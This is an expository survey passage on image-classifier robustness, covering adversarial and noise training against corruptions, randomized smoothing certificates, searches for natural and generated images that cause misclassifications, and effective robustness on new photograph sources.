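Results from 2019 and 2020 conflict on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by almost five points, while Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points, from 39.2% to 29.1%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also lost about 15 points of accuracy on clean images, which could account for the whole drop on ImageNet-C.

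Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used networks trained for the standard attack limits, which may not be the best for handling corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ limits. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A single-step attack, which takes little compute, is enough for training at the small limit.

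The next table compares this with noise training on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class. The researchers chose the limits and noise levels separately for each dataset.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
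| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

The two noise rows differ because a network can adapt to one strength of noise. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.8. A network trained only on images with this noise gets almost no examples at shorter distances from the originals. Kireev and colleagues found that the loss of such a network was higher with weaker noise than with the noise it had trained on. Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training doesn't have the problem, because it searches for the highest loss anywhere within the perturbation limit.

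Adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 gave an 8.8-point gain on CIFAR-10-C, although the corruptions are typically about ten times as large as that limit. On ImageNet-100-C, the gain was less than a point, and adding noise to half the training images did much better. The test corruptions include Gaussian noise, so this comparison favours noise training. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training with a small limit did not match AugMix, and it reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

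Kireev and colleagues also searched for small changes to the signals inside the network, as a fast way to find alterations that keep an image looking similar. Adding this search to AugMix raised its accuracy slightly, to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C, but lowered its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images by 1.3 points.

### Searching for the worst kind of noise

Rusak and colleagues gave the search a different target. Instead of looking for the worst change to each image, they looked for the worst distribution of noise. Their adversarial noise training uses a second, very small network that turns Gaussian random numbers into another kind of noise. It processes each pixel position independently, so it cannot draw patterns across the picture, and the program rescales its output to a fixed ℓ2 length. Training alternates between two steps:

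1. Adjust the noise network so that its noise raises the classifier's average loss.
2. Adjust the classifier so that its loss falls on a batch with 50% clean images, 30% with the current noise, and 20% with noise from earlier versions of the noise network.

Training on older noise keeps the classifier from forgetting how to handle it. The researchers also restart the noise network from scratch at regular intervals, in case it gets stuck on one kind of noise. The learned noise was much more damaging to an ordinary ResNet-50 than Gaussian noise. The median length of the noise needed to cause an error was 16.2 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

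The method was compared with well-tuned random noise, added to half of the images with σ = 0.5. Both approaches started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, older noise left out | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
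| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Random noise provides ten points of the improvement on ImageNet-C, and the search adds 1.7. When the noise corruptions, which resemble the training images, are excluded, the search adds only 0.6 points, and AugMix does better than random or learned noise. The search helps much more against noise itself. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 136.7 after training on learned noise, compared with 74.8 after training on random noise.

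A version whose noise network could also produce patterns up to three pixels wide did better on snow. Combined with training images restyled as paintings, it reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 50.6% with the noise corruptions excluded. Both scores are slightly better than AugMix's, but clean accuracy fell to 74.1%.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee if the classifier uses it after training as well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each one, and returns the most common label. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then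 cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No attack within that distance can change the answer, however good its search is.

The proof starts by moving the image by some change δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share of votes for the original label falls to

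Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share from 99% to 63% in the worst case. The label keeps its majority until the length reaches 0.58.

This is the same half-space formula that Ford and colleagues use, with an error rate of μ = 1 − p_A. It gives the distance to an error for a linear classifier, but for a smoothed classifier it gives a distance within which the answer stays the same. The base network may well misclassify an image only 0.02 away, but one such error has little effect on a vote over thousands of noisy copies.

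Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If 99,000 copies get the guessed label, the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is 0.57 instead of 0.58. Even if all 100,000 do, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. If the lower limit is not above one half, the method gives no guarantee.

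The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only useful if that classifier recognizes noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it with Gaussian augmentation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results with and without noise in training for a related method, which uses Laplace noise and gives guarantees in the ℓ1 norm. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 55.7% with the training noise and 10.6% without it, about the same as random guessing.

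Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

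Larger radii require stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. The radii are also small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. If all 150,000 values in an ImageNet image change by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 allows only about a third of a brightness step per value. A guarantee at this radius therefore does not cover most perturbations within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

### Newer certification methods

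Later methods often add noise to the image, remove most of it with a diffusion model, and label the result with an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier. The classifier no longer needs training on noisy images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.6%, far above that of a ResNet-50.

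However, the diffusion model does not remove the noise perfectly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the remaining error to the model's wrong estimates of the noise, which make the denoised images differ systematically from clean ones. Its method trains the classifier to withstand these differences, using an adversarial objective aimed at the noise estimate. In September 2025 it set new records for certified ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already combined search and noise by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. In such combinations, the noise provides the guarantee and the search helps make the classifier's votes more consistent.

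The main practical obstacle to certification is computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* tries to avoid running the classifier many times on each new image by learning to estimate the radius from other images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as approximately linear around each image. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, and took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies.

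### A noise defence from 2026

Adding noise at test time can also mask gradients, making a classifier look more robust than it is. A fair test of this defence averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to each image and then smooth it with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They do this both when training the classifier and when using it. They reason that noise and filters block differently shaped regions of errors, so combining them should block more than either alone.

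The first test used a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Under PGD with a limit of about 8/255, noise alone raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 25.5%, and noise with the filter raised it to 36.5%. When the attack averaged over the noise, these figures fell to 12.0% and 18.9%. About half of the apparent robustness therefore came from the noise interfering with the attack, but the combination still did better than noise alone.

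They then added the noise and filter to adversarially trained WideResNets. The last column shows accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| Same, with noise and filter | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 150 million generated images, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
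| WRN-82-12, 50 million generated images, with noise and filter | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The largest network's accuracy is above the RobustBench leader's 73.71% under standard AutoAttack but slightly below it under the averaged attack. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower than the leader's. It is smaller than the leader and was trained on a tenth as many generated images, so the method may still save a lot of computation.

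The gain for the smaller network is also probably smaller than it looks. Stalder and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for plain adversarial training, and their WRN-28-10 without noise is about three points less robust than the published one. Compared with the published 67.31%, the improvement under the averaged attack is 3.6 points instead of 6.5.

Even the averaged attack may be too weak. The largest network applies the filter 100 times to each image, and long chains of repeated operations are a known cause of masked gradients. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, because the advantage at large perturbations shrank under an attack they designed to get around it. Some advantage remained, but MeanSparse's history on the leaderboard is a reason to wait for attacks by other researchers.

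## Searching for realistic images that cause errors

PGD and grid search start from an image and alter it. Researchers can also search for whole images that a classifier gets wrong, such as an ordinary photograph of a dragonfly on an unusual background. These errors matter even without an attacker, because a camera could produce such images. But without an original image to take the label from, the correct label isn't known in advance. Someone has to check each image or trust that an image generator drew what the prompt described.

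### Filtering photographs for ImageNet-A

The simplest search collects many photographs and keeps those that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used it to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. (Despite the title, these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nobody altered them.) They chose classes that would be embarrassing to confuse, then worked in four steps:

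1. Download photographs with matching user labels or tags, mainly from the nature site iNaturalist and from Flickr.
2. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if any crop gets the correct label, or if either network gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, so that no single error dominates.
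4. Select by hand the photographs that are clear and show only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering out those that were too easy for the networks left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80. Because the first filter discarded almost nine in ten photographs, a low score on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. The researchers estimate that people who know the classes classify about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly.

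A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.17%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A score near zero was almost guaranteed, though, because the filter had removed nearly every image that a ResNet-50 gets right. Networks with other designs also did badly, which is more informative. DenseNet-121 scored around 2%, and a small vision transformer scored 19.0%.

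The table shows what different kinds of training did for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | 2.30% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
| Cutout | 4.4% |
| MixUp | 6.6% |
| CutMix | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million images | 11.41% |

No augmentation added much more than five points. The augmentations also ranked differently than on CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix did far better than Cutout and CutMix. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit, because the filter selected photographs that ordinary ResNet-50s get wrong. A network that makes just as many errors, but on different photographs, would also score higher.

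Changing the network helped more. Res2Net, a ResNet-50 with redesigned blocks, reached 14.59%, and a 152-layer version reached 22.4%. A larger vision transformer had the best result in the study, 28.2%, though its training included MixUp and other strong augmentation.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-A since then

The best networks now do about as well on ImageNet-A as Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. *Perception Encoder* (2025) trains a network to match pictures with their captions, using 5.4 billion pairs from the web and then 22 million videos. The network can classify "zero-shot", which means that it picks the class name closest to the picture, without training on ImageNet's labels.

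| Version | Weights in the image network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.09 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| L | 0.32 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| G | 1.88 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The largest version is 7 points more accurate than the smallest on ImageNet and 30 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. The larger versions also receive larger images, so model size is not the only difference. *IronViT* (2026) lists a slightly higher score, 90.24%, for the middle version.

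A network can score well on ImageNet-A without learning from captions. *DINOv3* (2025) learns from images alone, and a linear classifier trained on its features with ImageNet's labels reaches 86.9%. Under the same test, the largest Perception Encoder reaches 89.0%. These networks are all large and were trained on enormous collections of images. Such collections may include some of the Flickr and iNaturalist photographs in ImageNet-A, which would make the scores a little too high.

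ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 from 2019 misclassified. Newer networks can score high on it and still have comparable weaknesses, and finding any requires a new search.

### Generating images from captions of failures

A search through photographs can only find scenes that somebody has photographed. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generated the images instead. They used Imagen, which draws a picture from a text prompt, and Flamingo, which describes a picture in words. Their main target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the class "fly", the search goes as follows:

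1. Generate many images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. Classify them and record the failure rate. To leave out near misses, the researchers ignore confusions between closely related classes.
3. Group the misclassified images by predicted label and by similarity, which saves work later.
4. Caption each group. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.
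5. Generate new images from the caption, and compare their failure rate with the one from step 2.
6. Test each sentence of the caption separately and drop adjectives, to find a short description that still causes errors.

A caption mentions many details, most of which may have nothing to do with the error. The second round of generation goes beyond describing mistakes by testing whether those details matter. If new images with the same details fail no more often than plain ones, the details appeared in the original failure by coincidence.

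For flies, the short description was "it is on a flower". The table compares failure rates with and without the added words.

| Class and added words | All serious errors | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

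The network mistook flies for bees 497 times as often, a factor that is so large partly because the error was rare at first. Even on flowers, the network labelled only about one fly in 140 a bee. Serious errors of all kinds became nine times as common.

Measuring such rare errors takes many images. Wiles and colleagues kept generating until 20 images received the chosen wrong label, so the number of images needed was about 20 divided by the error rate. This took 1.4 million images of flies without the flower and 2,800 with it. The baseline for Persian cats took 9.1 million images. A rate based on 20 errors has a standard error of about 22%, and a ratio of two such rates has one of about 32%. The 497-fold increase could therefore easily have been 350-fold or 650-fold, but chance cannot explain a rise of that size.

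The search also missed a worse failure close to one it had found. When the researchers wrote a prompt by hand with the Persian cat walking in snow, the network misclassified 0.016% of the images as "snow leopard", five times the rate for a green background.

### Transfer to other networks and to photographs

To check whether the errors depended on peculiarities of one generator's images, Wiles and colleagues gave the same prompts to two other generators, with 30 images per prompt. With DALL·E 2, the network labelled none of the plain flies as bees, but it labelled nine of the 30 flies on flowers as bees. With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from four to 16 when the crayfish was in a net, but failures on flies rose only from one to two when the fly was on a flower.

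They then took 30 photographs per description from Google Image Search. Misclassifications as "bee" rose from none to two when the fly was on a flower, and misclassifications as "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when the crayfish was in a net. If the setting made no difference, both bee errors would occur in the flower photographs about 25% of the time, and all four fence errors would occur in the net photographs about 6% of the time. These results agree with those from the generated images, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

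Tests on other networks used many more images. Starting from captions of the photographs in ImageNet-A, Wiles and colleagues generated 12,332 images that their ResNet-50 got wrong and 9,536 that a vision transformer got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of the first one's set, and a second transformer failed on 77% of the first transformer's. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K failed on 39% to 53% of the ResNet-50's set and 50% to 61% of the transformer's. Most of the errors are therefore not specific to one training run. Some of the shared errors, however, could come from images that don't show the intended object, which every classifier would be counted as getting wrong.

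### Choosing which descriptions to test

Most of those millions of images were produced while waiting for a rare error to appear. A search that chooses its descriptions systematically can use far fewer. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PromptAttack, which starts with a list of attributes written by people who know where the classifier will be used. For pictures of minivans, PromptAttack varies the viewpoint, the van's size and colour, the weather and the background, which gives 18,720 combinations.

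PromptAttack tests only 1,230 of the possible combinations, which it selects using combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. The selection guarantees that every choice of values for any three attributes occurs at least once. For example, a rear view of an orange van in front of a forest will appear with some size and some weather. Stable Diffusion generates 16 images per combination, so the test needs 19,680 images instead of almost 300,000.

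The search found that several networks misclassify a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as a snowplow. VGG16 made this error on 25% of the generated images, and a vision transformer made it on 300 of 1,000. Changing any single attribute of an ordinary minivan picture did not mislead the transformer, so a search that varies one attribute at a time would have missed the error. In a separate experiment on pictures of people, one network labelled up to 25% of the images in some subgroups, including old African men with long hair, as apes. Such an error is serious even if it has little effect on average accuracy.

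Combinatorial testing fixes its list in advance, so it cannot use early results to decide what to try next. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, let each result guide the next choice. Their classifier only has to decide whether a picture shows a dog, which it does with over 99% accuracy on ImageNet. They test it on 1,032 combinations of weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint:

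1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on ten random combinations, with 50 images each.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts accuracy from the attributes.
3. Test the combination that the model rates most likely to be worse than any found so far.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat.

To judge the method, the researchers first measured all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Guided search found all of the worst 10% of combinations after testing about 300 according to one figure, or about 40% of the total according to the text. That would save 60% to 70% of the computing time. A genetic algorithm came second, and combinatorial testing was not much better than random choice.

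The comparison is a little unfair to combinatorial testing, which is meant to provide even coverage, not speed. The predictive model that Le Coz and colleagues preferred adds up a separate effect for each attribute value. That worked for dogs, but it would probably not have predicted the minivan error, which appears only when several attributes coincide.

### Searching a generator's latent space

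Prompts can only express what words can. An image generator called a GAN instead turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and a search can adjust those numbers directly. In February 2026, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested two ways of doing this. The first blends the code of an image with that of a rival class and uses binary search to find the smallest share of the rival that changes the classifier's answer. The other only moves the code w towards the average code w̄:

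w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the image unchanged. Lowering ψ, known as truncation, makes the image more typical and usually more realistic. The search lowers ψ until the label changes.

Truncation also made blending more efficient on CIFAR-10. Without it, 275 starting points led to 13 errors on images that human reviewers accepted as valid, while with ψ = 0.5, 118 starting points led to 16. The accepted images also became more alike, as expected when every code moves towards the same average. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing, blending found errors at a lower rate than truncation alone, although the abstract reports a higher rate. Truncation alone gave 25 valid errors from 93 starting points, while the best setting for blending gave 22 from 169.

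### Searching real photographs with people and agents

Another way to avoid a generator's mistakes is to search a large collection of photographs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that searches LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion web images. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the picture. A user types a description such as "stop sign", looks at the photographs that CLIP retrieves, and marks the ones the classifier got wrong. The next query combines the description with up to three of those failures, so each round moves towards photographs that resemble earlier errors. The language model GPT-3 generates further descriptions to try.

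In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with this feedback as without it. Gao and colleagues then collected new photographs for 30 of the descriptions, covering six ImageNet classes. A large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.47% of them, compared with 1.33% of photographs retrieved using only the class name. Descriptions from Domino, which groups a classifier's errors automatically and captions the groups, had failure rates of 7% to 9%. Between a third and three-fifths of Domino's captions, depending on the version, were nonsensical or left out the class.

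Newer systems hand more of this work to models:

- Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for photographs in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. The program optimizes generated images to mislead the model, then retrieves real photographs that resemble them. It found over 19,000 groups of such photographs, with 950,000 images in all.
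- *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that forms hypotheses about what a classifier relies on and tests them on generated images. One of its tools describes images without knowing the current hypotheses, which should make the agent less likely to see only what it expects.
- In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model lists reasons why a vision model might fail at a task, each with a prompt for finding test images.
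- *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to ask another model questions that it answers wrongly. This search varies the questions, not the images.

PromptAttack requires an expert to list the attributes in advance. If a model generates them instead, the search depends on whether the model can generate the relevant ones.

### Wrong labels and biased generators

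The most basic objection to generated test images is that a classifier may be marked wrong because the image doesn't match its label. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. These images can make up a much larger share of the collected failures, because the search keeps only apparent failures and nearly every wrong object will look like one. If a classifier is right about 99% of the correctly drawn images, roughly 60% of the collected failures would be the generator's mistakes. Longer prompts can make this worse. When Imagen was asked to draw a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one image showed the lemon and no saltshaker.

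Comparing classifiers on the same images helps to separate the classifier's mistakes from the image generator's. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, misclassified only 1% of the orange minivans as snowplows, compared with 25% for VGG16, so badly drawn vans cannot explain most of VGG16's errors. PromptAttack also ranks combinations by the median score of their 16 images, which a few bad images hardly affect. Le Coz and colleagues use CLIP to discard images that don't match their prompt, though this may also discard valid images that are hard to recognize.

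Human review is the most direct check, and it can remove many candidates. In the study by Merabishvili and colleagues, reviewers accepted only 13 of 25 CIFAR-10 candidates found without truncation. A search for images on the border between two classes is especially likely to produce images that people cannot label either.

Generators also have biases. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues counted nine blue ones among 100 generated crayfish. Generated pictures also tend to be too easy to classify. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the plain generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. The failure rates therefore don't show how often a classifier will fail in use, although comparing them between prompts can still be informative.

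Naming attributes in the prompt corrects part of an image generator's bias toward common combinations. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from "An image of a car" and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When the prompts named each combination equally often, each made up at least 0.5%. This does not help with things that the generator cannot draw.

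Tests on generated images can also understate how often a classifier fails on real photographs. Metzen and colleagues selected 16 photographs from LAION-5B that matched the orange minivan description. ConvNeXt-B classified six of them (38%) as snowplows, compared with 1% of the generated images. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but a developer who had relied on the generated images would have considered this network safe.

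### When a search finds nothing

As with pixel attacks, a search that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If a classifier labels all 16 images of a combination correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). With 50 images, it could be as high as about 6%. Both bounds apply only to images that this generator produces from this prompt.

Some failures are also hard to describe in words, such as those that depend on the layout of a scene. Photo collections have gaps too, and Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images.

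### Retraining on the errors

Gao and colleagues tested whether they could fix the failures they found. They took 20 photographs for each of their 30 descriptions and continued training ViT-H/14 on these 600 images. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 photographs of the same six classes, retrieved with only the class name.

| Test photographs | Before | After 600 generic images | After 600 found images |
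|---|---|---|---|
| Same descriptions, new LAION-5B images | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Same descriptions, Google images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting descriptions | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five shifted test sets, the six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five shifted test sets, all classes | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

None of the test photographs were in the training set, so the network did more than memorize its corrections. The generic images account for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on new LAION-5B photographs, and the search accounts for the other 8.7. On the shifted test sets, which include ImageNet-A, the search contributed only 1.9 of the 6 points gained on the six classes.

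Retraining might also have replaced the old errors with new ones. A network that mistook lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé could learn to label any bowl of soup "lemon". The 19 contrasting descriptions, which include consommé, test for this, and accuracy on them did not fall.

Coherent groups of errors seem much easier to repair than a broad mixture. When Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The filter had deliberately limited how often each confusion occurred, so learning to classify one photograph correctly helped little with the others. ViT-H/14 is also a far stronger network than ResNet-50, which may explain part of the difference. Augustin and colleagues later trained the vision-language model PaliGemma on the misleading photographs that DASH had found for it, and it then falsely detected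 absent objects less often.

The contrasting descriptions cover only side effects the researchers thought of. Adversarial training repeats its search at every step, but Gao and colleagues searched once, retrained once, and did not search the retrained network for new errors. They suggest that several rounds could work better. A second search would also show whether errors had become harder to find or just occurred with different descriptions that nobody had tried.

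## Performance on photographs from new sources

Robustness to noise or to small changes found by search may not carry over to photographs from a new source, because these photographs may not resemble any of the altered copies used in random augmentation or adversarial training.

Two test sets measure how well ImageNet classifiers perform on photographs from new sources. Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2 in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but most classifiers score around 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. ObjectNet consists of photographs that crowd workers took of objects from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds, and 113 of its classes also occur in ImageNet.

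### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from the usual benefit of higher ordinary accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took 78 standard ImageNet networks and fitted a curve, β, that gives the expected accuracy on the new test set for each accuracy on the old one. (The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are expressed as log odds.) The effective robustness of a network f is

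ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new photographs.

Suppose standard networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet score 64% on ImageNetV2, and those with 85% score 75%. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. One that scores 85% and 75% does better on ImageNetV2 but has an effective robustness of zero, because standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy do as well.

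A method can also raise effective robustness while making the classifier less accurate. Suppose adversarial training lowers the first network's acc₁ from 76% to 60% and its accuracy on the new photographs, acc₂, from 64% to 50%. If standard networks with an acc₁ of 60% have an acc₂ of 48%, the network's effective robustness is 2 points, even though its acc₂ fell by 14 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in acc₂ that a method causes its relative robustness, which here is −14 points. A useful method should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

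### Results for 204 ImageNet networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 86 with some robustness method, mostly adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet. The curve fits the standard networks closely on both ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Most of the augmented and adversarially trained networks also lie close to it, so these methods gave little or no effective robustness on either test set.

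The main exceptions were networks trained on more data, and their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A very accurate network that used 300 million Google images had 1.1, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google images had −0.23, so more images are evidently not enough by themselves. When the researchers trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

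Adversarial training did better on video. In this test, a network has to label a frame and up to ten frames on either side of it correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. This is plausible, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly and scoring a network on the worst one resembles an attack. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on those worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, because adversarial training had already lowered their accuracy so much.

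Both methods helped with the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, compared with 22.7 for an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers and 29.1 for the best network trained on extra data. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was also 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's. Both methods can therefore carry over to images nobody altered. The evidence against them comes mainly from ordinary photographs, where the gains were hardest to find.

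### Why corruption scores were a poor guide

Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation. The correlation between resistance to PGD and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

Part of the explanation is that effective robustness corrects for clean accuracy. An augmentation that improves a network's score on ImageNet-C often improves its clean accuracy too, and the correction subtracts the gain on new photographs that this improvement predicts. Nearly all the networks also had an effective robustness close to zero on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict.

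A corruption alters the pixels of a photograph but keeps the same object, pose and background, while a new collection of photographs can change all three. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation helps most with corruptions similar to the alterations used in training, and few of those alterations resemble a new camera angle, such as a chair photographed from below. Taori and colleagues found that performance on new photographs correlated more strongly with performance on some corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, than on others. But networks trained on those corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs, so the correlation does not give developers a method for improving it.

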